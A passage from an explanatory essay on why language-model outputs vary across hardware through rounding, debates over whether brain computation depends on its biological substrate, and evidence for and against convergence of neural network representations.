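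Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur. For small values of *x*, the share of tokens whose score difference is below *x* is about 0.1*x*, though the multiplier varied between models from 0.06 to 0.17. In bfloat16, switching chips typically shifted the difference by 0.063. Only a shift in one direction reverses the order, so the chance of a change at any one token is roughly

½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003

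The chance of at least one change in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^*L*, which is 26% for 100 tokens and 95% for 1,000. This is a rough estimate. The researchers' fuller version of the calculation typically predicted about 1.5 times as much divergence as they measured.

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, and rounding differences between chips can change that answer only if the top two categories nearly tie. A network that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99.9% on one chip will give it practically the same probability on another. A model that writes a long description of the street chooses hundreds of words, and rounding can change the choice wherever the top two candidates nearly tie, although many of these changes will be harmless rewordings.

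### Spread in accuracy and answer length

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives standard deviations across the set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, at temperature zero. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 11 significant binary digits. The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

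| Model | Accuracy in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32 (percentage points) | Answer length in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15, 5.74, 0 | 9,190, 5,990, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60, 6.00, 0 | 9,349, 7,822, 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71, 0, 0 | 211, 48, 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92, 1.30, 0 | 119, 50, 0 |

The largest accuracy figure, 9.15 points, is a standard deviation, so the best and worst set-ups must have been further apart than the "up to 9% variation" described in the paper's summary. But the test's small size exaggerates the problem. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. Average accuracy can be fairly stable even when almost all the individual answers vary. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread in bfloat16 was only 0.8 to 1.6 points, although more than 90% of the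 first model's answers diverged somewhere between set-ups.

Answer lengths are harder to compare across models, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Still, rounding has more chances to affect a longer answer.

Researchers often sample many answers at random and average the scores instead. Yuan and colleagues found that this reduces the effect of the hardware, though their figures do not separate that effect well from the randomness of sampling. With 64 samples per AIME problem, the first model's average accuracy varied more between set-ups in FP32 (0.74 points) than in bfloat16 (0.37). Rounding cannot explain this, because FP32 is the more precise format.

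### One chip or several

Those 12 set-ups mix changes of chip with changes of batch size and number of GPUs. Cooper and colleagues separated the effects of chip and batch size by running three models on four sets of questions, each time on a single A100, L40S or H100. Repeated runs on the same chip could group the questions into different batches. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and question set, between 6% and 25% of pairs of answers from these repeated runs differed, and in the other two none did. Between 31% and 100% of problems produced different answers on at least one pair of chips.

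The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because a problem has several chances to differ when there are three chips. But the underlying scores also show that the chip mattered much more in these tests than the other questions in the batch. On one chip, the difference between the top two tokens' scores was identical to the last bit at 95% to 99% of positions, while between chips it typically shifted by 0.063.

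The workload may matter more on a public service, where the batch size rises and falls with demand, whereas Cooper and colleagues kept it at 32 or below. In the Feynman test, the most common answer appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so at least 92% of pairs of answers differed, although that test also used a much larger model.

Fu and colleagues measured how much a model's probabilities varied from run to run on an A100, an A6000, an H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910, and report almost the same amount of variation on each chip. This doesn't show that the chips agree with each other, because two chips could vary equally around different values.

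Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found less. Both may be right, because Fu's team varied the other prompts in the batch and Yuan's team compared results across different numbers of GPUs.

### Remedies and what they cost

Higher precision makes each rounding error smaller. Yuan and colleagues estimate that using FP32 throughout doubles both memory use and running time, so they developed LayerCast, which stores most weights in bfloat16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. Neither method guarantees identical answers, because the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens can be arbitrarily small. Ten times the precision still leaves about a tenth as many changed tokens.

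Fixing the order of addition removes the difference entirely. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-independent routines, which add each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests there are. With these routines, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, the routines do not make results match across different chips.

*LLM-42* describes a less restrictive system, which generates text in the usual fast way, periodically checks it against a slower calculation with a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. The checks run only for users who ask for repeatable answers.

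Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, fixes the order across chips as well. It avoids tensor cores and uses only basic operations that a published standard defines exactly. It covers the layers that do most of the arithmetic but not the attention step, in which tokens exchange information.

| Method | Different answers on one chip | Different answers between chips | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bfloat16 | 0–25% | 31–100% | fastest |
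| LayerCast | none | 0–0.51% | slower than ReproFuse |
| Batch-independent routines | none in 1,000 runs | not addressed | 42–55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26 |
| ReproFuse | none | 0–0.08% | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

The 0.08% comes from a single problem, in which two tokens tied exactly on the H100 but not on the other chips, though the final answer was the same. ReproFuse's speed looks better than it is because it is compared with LayerCast rather than with ordinary inference, which can use the tensor cores that ReproFuse gives up.

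### The case against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making models deterministic is the wrong goal, because a language model defines a probability for every possible answer and a single fixed answer hides the rest. The paper instead favors "distributional reproducibility", meaning that the proportions of different answers stay stable even if individual answers vary.

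Their experiments show that a single answer can understate what a model can do. LLaMA-3 met all the requirements for a summary 64% of the time when a search could choose among eight randomly sampled summaries, compared with 48% when the model always took the most probable token. For Mixtral-8×22B, the figures were 68% and 49%. Models also handled reworded questions better when the researchers took a majority vote of ten sampled answers.

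The argument is especially persuasive for safety testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts. A tester who looks only at its most likely answer will probably miss the dangerous one, but sampling 500 answers gives a 92% chance of seeing it at least once.

But this is only a case against relying on one answer, which repeatable arithmetic doesn't require. Joshi and colleagues compared the most probable answer with several sampled ones, and did not compare batch-independent routines with ordinary ones. Sampling can also be repeatable. If the computer recorded the starting value, or seed, of its random-number generator and added numbers in a fixed order, the tester could draw the same 500 answers again next month and check whether a repair had worked. Rounding errors are a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, because they affect mainly near-ties and vary with the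 server's workload.

The researchers accept deterministic modes for debugging, for checking whether an update has broken something, and for some kinds of training. The disagreement is mostly about what the default should be.

### Noise in neurons

The brain's response to the same stimulus also varies. In *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, Shadlen and Newsome (1998) put the variance of a cortical neuron's spike count, over repeats of the same stimulus, at about 1 to 1.5 times the mean. A neuron that averages 20 spikes would then have a standard deviation of 4.5 to 5.5, so 15 spikes on one trial and 25 on the next would not be unusual.

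Some of the variability in neural responses comes from physical chance, such as the random release of the chemicals that carry signals between cells. Rounding error doesn't involve chance, because combining the same numbers in the same order gives the same error every time. Engineers can fix the order if they accept the drawbacks.

Some of the neuron's variability may still resemble the server's. An animal's attention and alertness change between trials, and an experimenter who doesn't measure them will record their effects as noise, much as the effects of other people's requests look like noise to someone using a chatbot. An engineer can log the whole batch and run it again, but nobody can return a brain to its state before a trial.

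The sizes are not directly comparable, because a spike count comes from one cell and a token probability comes from a whole network. A person's judgement also draws on many neurons, so it can be much steadier than any one of them.

### Repeatability and audits

Hardware differences affect repeatability more directly than the other two senses of predictability. This matters to anyone who later has to show what a model did. Cooper and colleagues mention finance, healthcare and law, where an auditor may need to reproduce a model's exact response. If the new response differs, the cause could be a different chip, a busier server, or a company that quietly substituted a cheaper model.

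In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) propose a commercial system that would settle such disputes. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, which anyone can challenge. A committee then reruns the request, and the operator loses a deposit if the two answers differ by even one byte. Under ordinary inference, an honest operator could lose the deposit because a different chip or software version can change the answer, so the system fixes the GPU type and software versions for each request. An auditor could allow small differences instead, but then a slightly altered model might pass.

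Small differences can also disturb training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers and another updates its weights. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, even with identical weights. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs produce identical results, bit for bit, prevented the collapse, but a standard statistical correction also did.

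Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the probabilities from a single run to judge how vulnerable an answer is to these problems, because the probabilities show near-ties. But they don't show how a near-tie will be resolved on another machine, or how the rest of the answer will continue.

Even repeatable arithmetic doesn't make a model's answers predictable. Cooper and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.2's standard prompt includes the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone altered the answers to as many as 37.6% of the prompts, including in tests of methods that otherwise gave identical answers. Each answer was repeatable for its date, but a user would have no reason to expect the date to affect a mathematics problem.

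## Whether brain computation can be separated from its material

Engineers can move a trained network from one digital chip to another, and little changes except the rounding. Nobody has moved a brain's processing to another material, and scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could. Those who doubt it make three different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- Silicon cannot do the processing that brains do.
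- Silicon can do it, but at much greater cost.
- Silicon can do it, but without any experience.

Only the claims about ability and cost matter for what a machine can register, since registering something doesn't require experience.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on a system's functional or computational properties and not on its material, as *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains. A well-known argument for this view is based on a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one by one. Chalmers (1995) develops the argument in detail in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* and credits several earlier discussions.

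By a system's functional organisation, Chalmers means its components, the states each component can be in, and the way each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. The replacement keeps this organisation fixed:

1. A silicon chip replaces one neuron and "performs precisely the same local function". Tiny converters translate the electrical and chemical signals around it into digital form and back.
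2. A second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips exchange digital signals directly, so they need no converters between them.
3. This continues until no neurons are left.

The thought experiment in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons assumes that each chip does exactly what its neuron did. It follows that the person behaves normally throughout. For example, a driver whose visual cortex is half silicon still brakes for a pedestrian. This behavior is not evidence that silicon can do the brain's processing, because the thought experiment assumes that it can.

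If the all-silicon person has no experience, it must have either vanished when a single chip went in or faded gradually. Vanishing would be a more abrupt break than any known law of nature allows. If it faded, someone halfway through would see faint pink where he used to see bright red, and would sincerely insist that it was still bright red, even though his reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that experience wouldn't fade.

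In a second version, a switch passes control back and forth between a neural circuit and an equivalent chip. If the material affected colour experience, a person's experience of an apple could flip between red and blue as they looked at it, without their noticing.

Critics can accept the odd result that a person's experience could fade without the person noticing. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects Chalmers's reasoning, arguing in part that consciousness is associated with vagueness. Chalmers presents the argument as plausible rather than as a proof.

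Chalmers also considers the objection that no chip could do even one neuron's job. He sees little evidence for this, and replies that it wouldn't affect his principle, which is only that systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences. Mogensen points out that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the brain's detailed organisation. Chalmers could therefore be right about experience even if a silicon visual cortex were impossible.

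### Whether a chip could match a neuron

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block deny that chips could replace neurons. Pober and Schwitzgebel summarise these philosophers' evidence in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through membranes and acts inside cells. Blood flow and supporting cells called glia also influence firing, and many changes build up inside a neuron without causing an immediate spike. A chip would have to reproduce all these effects, and Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that probably only another biological neuron could.

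One reply is to copy more of the brain than its neurons. Chalmers says that if glia matter, they count as components and the surgeons replace them too. A simulation of a whole brain could likewise include nitric oxide and blood flow. Each addition would require more computation, but none obviously makes the simulation impossible. A single chip among living neurons is harder to get right, because it has to absorb and release real chemicals in the right places.

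Exactness may also be unnecessary. Cortical neurons vary by several spikes from one trial to the next, and people still see well. A substitute that was off by one spike might therefore do no harm, if the errors were independent. Across 10,000 substitutes, independent errors of one spike would shift the average by only about 0.01 spikes. But if every substitute fired one spike too many, the average would be off by a full spike, and adversarial changes to a picture add up in the same way.

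The objection is strong against exact replacement but much weaker against a machine that detects the same features by other means. Silicon retinas already approximate several kinds of ganglion cell, and ordinary artificial neural networks recognise objects without imitating neurons in any detail.

Pober and Schwitzgebel also abandon exact replacement, but they still think that consciousness is possible in very different materials. They call this substrate flexibility, a matter of degree: a cup can be glass or ceramic, but it can't be air. Their argument has three premises:

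1. The universe contains, at some time in its history, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, meaning species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

A thousand species would be about one for every billion galaxies, whereas one survey found a median scientific estimate of more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. The second premise is based on chemistry. Life could use different sets of amino acids from the twenty on Earth, and in sulphuric acid it might use silicon in many of its molecules, though still on a carbon scaffold. The third premise is a version of astronomy's Copernican principle that people should not assume they are specially privileged without evidence that they are. If only 2% of sophisticated species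 were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them.

Nobody has observed any of these species, so the argument depends on estimates about chemistry and evolution. It also extends only loosely to computers, because even if creatures with unfamiliar chemistry could hunt, communicate and cooperate, they would still be living things. The two authors disagree about what follows for AI. Pober would assume that current chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude silicon if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

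### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, both neuroscientists, accept that brains compute but deny that they do it as digital machines do. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2025), call their position biological computationalism. It has three parts:

- Brain processing is a hybrid. Spikes are discrete events, but they arise from voltages, chemical concentrations and electric fields that vary continuously.
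- It has no clean levels. A computer program runs the same way on any chip that supports the right instruction set, a fixed list of basic operations. In a brain, events inside one cell can alter the whole network and the network can alter the cell, so there is no separate algorithm to extract. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* quotes the paper's short version: "the substrate is the algorithm".
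- Metabolism shapes the processing. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts and cannot afford independent layers, so it reuses the same parts at several scales.

The evidence for hybrid processing is good. Some neurons never spike and instead signal with graded voltages. Research in the 1990s showed that these voltages can carry more information per second than spikes. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, can detect the order in which signals arrive. Electric fields from groups of neurons also change how readily nearby neurons fire, without any synapse between them.

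The evidence about levels is harder to interpret. In a talk on the paper, Milinkovic described measurements of how tightly large-scale brain activity depends on small-scale activity. The link was stronger in waking people than in people anaesthetised with propofol or xenon. But it was also weak in REM sleep, when people often dream vividly, and ketamine sometimes strengthened it. The measure doesn't follow consciousness in any simple way. A strong statistical link between scales also doesn't prove that no algorithm could describe both.

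A digital computer can also approximate continuous processes. In theory a voltage can take infinitely many values, but noise limits how many of them make a difference. If noise blurs a signal by 1% of its range, a cell can distinguish roughly 100 levels at any moment, and seven binary digits can represent 128. Averaging over time would recover finer differences, which the computer could match by using more digits. The difficulty is that a brain has so many of these signals, so the question is again how many computing resources are needed. Silicon can also process continuous signals directly, as the pixels of an event camera do when they compare continuously varying voltages without a clock.

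Milinkovic and Aru seem to accept much of this. They allow in Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* that digital systems can become more capable, and say the crucial question is not whether the material is literally biological. They think a conscious machine would need the right kind of physical process, perhaps in neuromorphic or fluid-based hardware, and they describe their conditions as at best necessary. Their case is mainly about experience and gives little reason to expect digital machines to fail to register what brains register.

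SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) reports a good objection from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who asks why computation should be inseparable from its material in consciousness when it isn't in other bodily functions, such as motor control. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that only the result of a movement matters, while an experience may depend on how the system produces it. But that answer would group pedestrian detection with motor control, as a task where only the result matters.

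### Efficiency and evolution

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is more concerned with what is feasible than with what is possible in principle. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description rich enough to account for its behaviour and engineers can implement that description in a fundamentally different material using a feasible amount of resources.

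She argues that brains fail this test. Processes that exploit the particular properties of their material use less energy and matter than processes that could run on anything. Energy was scarce during evolution, so natural selection favoured the material-specific kind. Moving such a process to another material would drastically increase the energy and matter it needs.

Chemical signalling is her best example. A spike usually ends with the release of a transmitter, whose effect depends on the shapes of particular proteins. In living tissue the molecules fit together or don't, while a computer has to calculate the result. She also cites an estimate that a brain uses about 17 watts and a large computing cluster about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. But a cluster can serve many people or run many jobs at once, so a fair comparison would measure the energy that each uses for the same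 task.

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, takes the opposite view. He regards spikes as medium independent and cites the success of convolutional networks as models of the visual system. Chirimuuta replies that a useful model may leave out physical details, so its success doesn't show that the brain implements its mathematics. This is a fair point about how brains work, but a network can recognise a pedestrian even if it only resembles the visual system.

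The argument from evolution has a similar limit. Evolution acted only on living cells, so it provides no comparison with silicon. Even if brains use their own material very efficiently, another material might do some of the same jobs using little energy. A solar-powered pocket calculator does long division on far less power than a brain. Chirimuuta's conclusion, however, is about the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and efficiency, which no calculator has. She also accepts that a breakthrough in computing or power generation could change what is feasible.

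The amount of computation required still affects what machines register in practice. To reduce it, most vision transformers use patches instead of single pixels, and Gemini by default receives only one frame of video per second. The models can therefore miss details that the same chips could have processed.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed saving energy by giving up the separation of software from hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he describes analog computers that learn to use the quirks of their own components. He calls this mortal computation because what each computer learns is useful only on its own hardware and dies with it.

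Suppose two analog chips should each turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The first chip's circuit makes every signal 10% too strong, so it learns a weight of 0.91 to compensate. The second makes every signal 10% too weak, so it learns a weight of 1.11. Copying the first chip's weight to the second would produce an output of 0.82. This is easy to correct with one weight, but a large chip would have millions of different quirks that nobody had measured. The second chip would have to learn by imitating the first one's outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

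*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) defines mortal computation more formally. A computation is immortal if it consists of reference operations, such as those in an instruction set, that a whole class of hardware can carry out, and mortal otherwise. Kleiner sees two ways to read Hinton. A mortal computation might be an ordinary one that no outside programmer fully knows, in which case better measurements could make it copyable. Or it might use physical properties that fall outside the standard theory of computation.

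Kleiner argues that functionalists should regard consciousness as mortal. If consciousness were a program, every conscious being would have to be able to carry out the program's operations. Some animals are presumably conscious, but nobody can program them, so they can't carry out those operations. He takes this as an initial reason to think that no current AI is conscious, though he leaves open whether a digital machine could realise a mortal computation.

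By the same reasoning, a mechanical adding machine's addition would also count as mortal, since nobody can program the machine, yet any computer can add. Kleiner could reply that the machine and the computer reach the same answer by different computations, since he distinguishes a computation from the mathematical function it computes. That may answer the objection to his argument about consciousness, but the argument still doesn't limit machine perception, because a digital system can register the same features as a brain without carrying out the same computation.

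### What identical copies share

Hinton sees exact copying as a great advantage of digital systems. Thousands of identical copies can train on different data and use averaging to share what each has learned. People must use slower methods, such as speech and demonstration.

Copying spreads blind spots as well. Suppose that a braking network misses the pedestrian in one of every 20 dusk scenes. If three systems had the same error rate but failed independently, all three would miss the pedestrian in only

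(1/20)³ = 1 in 8,000

scenes. Three identical copies that receive the same picture give the same answer, so all three miss the pedestrian in one scene out of 20. The extra copies add no protection.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Copies of a network in different cars receive images of the street from different angles, so one may succeed where another fails. Separately trained networks don't fail independently, since the same adversarial image often fools several of them. But the metamers of one network are usually unrecognizable to others, so separate training removes some of the peculiarities that exact copies share.

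Because copies of a machine perception system are identical, their blind spots are easier to find and repair. If a tester discovers that one copy misses people in dark clothing, the developer knows every copy has the problem and can send them all the same correction. Nobody can do this for human drivers, who have to learn separately. People also share some blind spots because they share an anatomy, so adding more drivers would not help anyone see a pedestrian lit only by an infrared lamp.

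### Machine experience

A machine that processed pictures as well as a brain but experienced nothing would pass every test of what it registers. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* argues that building a function into a machine doesn't establish that the machine feels anything, or that the function is unnecessary for feeling in animals. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes that a physical difference between a simulation and a living process doesn't show that consciousness needs biology.

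Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, devised a test case for functionalists. They simulated a simple brain responding to a visual stimulus, recorded every neuron's activity, and played the recording back into the same neurons. During an ordinary replay, the neurons would fire in the same pattern whatever the stimulus was, so they would no longer register it. It is much less clear whether any experience would remain, because the activity is the same as before.

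The philosopher Chappell asks how sparse an AI's experience might be, if it has any. What the system registers may set an upper limit on what it experiences. Chalmers observes that a dog's poorer colour experience goes with a poorer ability to tell colours apart. Similarly, a model that cannot separate a moving letter from the specks around it presumably doesn't experience the letter. But a model may also register thousands of features in a street scene and experience very few of them, or none, just as people's visual cortex registers differences that they are unaware of.

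## Whether different systems converge on the same representation

Brains and chips may work differently, but they face the same world, and there may be only a few good ways to represent it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks, proposing that as networks improve, their representations grow more alike, even when the networks differ in design, training task and type of data.

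The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In the hypothesis, a photograph of a street and a written description of it are like two shadows of the same events. A network trained on enough photographs and another trained on enough text should therefore learn the same statistical model of those events.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. A larger network can also compute more functions, which makes it more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. They acknowledge that sensors limit convergence. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so the representations of a system that only touches things may never fully match those of one that sees them.

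### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' representations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth in the other. Instead, they compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues' main measure works as follows:

1. They take a set of paired items, such as 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions.
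2. For each picture, they find the 10 other pictures whose representations in a vision model are closest to it.
3. They do the same for its caption in a language model.
4. They count how many items appear in both lists and divide by 10.

Suppose the item is a lighthouse. The vision model's ten neighbours include three other lighthouses, some chimneys and a windmill. The language model's ten include the same three lighthouses, some harbours and a shipwreck. The two models share three of the ten neighbours, so the item scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

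In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike by this measure. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, though their agreement was still low in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.135 for one pair of separately trained models on the 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01.

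### Correcting for chance

Other measures use every pair of items instead of only the nearest ones. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA builds a table of how similar the network's representations are for every pair of items, then scores how closely the two tables match, from 0 to 1.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores such as CKA can rise with a network's size even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the length of the list of numbers that represents an item. When the lists are long compared with the number of items, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs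 of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,024 about 3.2.

They correct for this by shuffling the items, so that each caption goes with a random picture, and recalculating the score many times. They then count only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffled data would usually reach. If that threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.25. When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, they also take the best score across layer pairs for each shuffle.

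After this correction, the growing similarity largely disappeared in the measures that use every pair of items. Nearest neighbours still overlapped, but the distances to them did not agree. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

### A much larger collection

Koepke and colleagues question even the agreement on neighbours. A collection of 1,024 items may contain only a handful of cars, so two models will give a photograph of a car the same neighbours for lack of alternatives. With millions of items, the vision model's neighbours can be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's can be captions about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and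 the score for a single neighbour from 0.058 to 0.001.

The fall is partly due to the test becoming harder as the collection grows. If two models agreed only on a pool of *m* suitable items and each chose ten of them at random, the expected score would be 10/*m*. A score of 0.135 would then correspond to a pool of 74 items, or 7% of the small collection, and a score of 0.008 to a pool of 1,250 items, or less than 0.01% of the large one. The latter would be fairly fine agreement, although a few items with very close matches could account for much of the average.

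A comparison within one type of data is more convincing. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data kept their agreement as the collection grew, while pairs of a picture model and a text model lost it, so a larger collection does not by itself rule out agreement. Agreement between picture and text models also stayed stable when the researchers set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, as one would expect if the models share broad categories.

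Two of their other results also count against the hypothesis. Among recent language models, agreement with vision models levelled off as the language models improved. Agreement also fell when a picture could have several valid captions, as pictures do outside tidy datasets. Koepke and colleagues prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of *Umwelten*, the perceptual worlds of different animals. On their account, picture and text models agree on what kinds of thing exist but arrange the members of each kind differently.

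### Untrained models that seem more alike

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that trained language models were less alike than models with random weights. On 800 reasoning problems, average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for those with random weights. This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks converged because they learn about the same world. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the observed convergence comes from the models' architecture.

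But this is the measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by width. For two sets of independent random numbers, CKA is roughly

*d*/(*d* + *n*)

where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of items. With 800 problems and a width of 4,096, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, that gives 0.84. An untrained network doesn't produce purely random numbers, but its score of 0.864 could be mostly chance. Trained networks tend to concentrate their activity in fewer directions, which lowers the contribution from chance. So the comparison is better evidence against uncorrected CKA than against learning.

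The results for trained models are more informative. The models agreed closely in the layers before an answer began to form (CKA 0.875) and much less afterwards (0.274). They were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. The neighbour measure, which width affects much less, showed the same pattern, at 0.645 and 0.584. If models became alike by representing reality correctly, they should be most alike where they succeed. They did meet that expectation on mathematics problems, so greater similarity on failed problems isn't a general pattern.

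### One rotation between models

The best recent evidence for convergence concerns what models do with their representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated a direction for each word, the small change to a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. These directions can steer a model, like the vectors that made a model prefer owls. Murphy and Brostow then tested whether a rotation could turn one model's directions into another's.

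Suppose each direction has only two numbers. In the first model, "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.8, 0.6). In the second, "dog" is (0, 1) and "cat" is (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn, which changes (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), takes both words from their directions in the first model to their directions in the second. If "elephant" is (0.6, 0.8) in the first model, the same turn predicts (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. If that prediction is right, the two models arrange the three words in the same relative positions, even though their numbers differ, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles.

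Real directions contain thousands of numbers, and the match is only approximate. But between language models, a rotation fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others had 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew. In one test across model types, researchers subtracted the representation of "dog" from that of "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. They rotated the result and added it to the representation of a dog photograph inside the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

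Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match, so the researchers repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted a rotation on nearly 600 category names, excluding any closely related to the 120 they used for testing. A word direction from a language model raised the score of the matching image category above almost all the others, and the reverse also worked.

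Chance is unlikely to explain the similarity. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA that corrects for chance, and late layers of different language models scored 0.78, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. But the result with classifiers is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' view, because a direction that means little more than "some kind of dog" could rank the right breed above almost all of the 1,000 categories. The classifiers also drew on human concepts, since people had chosen the categories and labelled the pictures.

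### Similarity to the brain

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to brains. If brains represent the same underlying reality as models do, then whatever brings models closer to that reality should also make them more like brains.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied networks with different designs, tasks and training data. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, which are the separate ways a network's representations of pictures vary. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brain activity, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

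This supports a common core, but the core seems small. Imaging that tracks blood flow averages over many neurons, so it may miss fine differences. Ten dimensions could separate animals from buildings without capturing everything a person uses to recognise a particular pedestrian. *MAME* likewise reports that people and networks match better on high-level features than in low-level processing.

### Shared mistakes

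Two systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, so researchers also compare errors. Error consistency measures whether two systems fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy would predict:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

where "agreement" means that both are right or both are wrong. If two people are each right 80% of the time and fail independently, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. If they actually agree on 80%, *κ* is (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.38. Real people score about the same on distorted pictures, at roughly 0.39, so even human agreement is only moderate.

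In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as pictures became harder to recognise. Their data covered 65 combinations of distortion type (such as blur, noise or low contrast) and strength, with four people for each. They ranked the distortions by how far each lowered people's accuracy. Earlier studies had often compared distortions by their technical settings, but blur at a setting of 5 may not be as hard as noise at a setting of 5. Xu and colleagues left out the most extreme distortions, at which people were only guessing.

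Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more like people's, and for blur and noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision-language models matched people's errors well in both ranges, though the ones tested were CLIP and BLIP, which are much older than current chat models.

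Xu and colleagues conclude that no model approaches the agreement between people, but their detailed results are a little less clear-cut. People agreed with each other about which pictures were hard more than almost any model agreed with people. But when a person and a model both misclassified a mildly distorted picture, several models chose the same wrong category nearly as often as another person would. People and models therefore seem to differ in what makes them misclassify a picture, but to be misled by some of the same features when they do.

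### Ducks and rabbits

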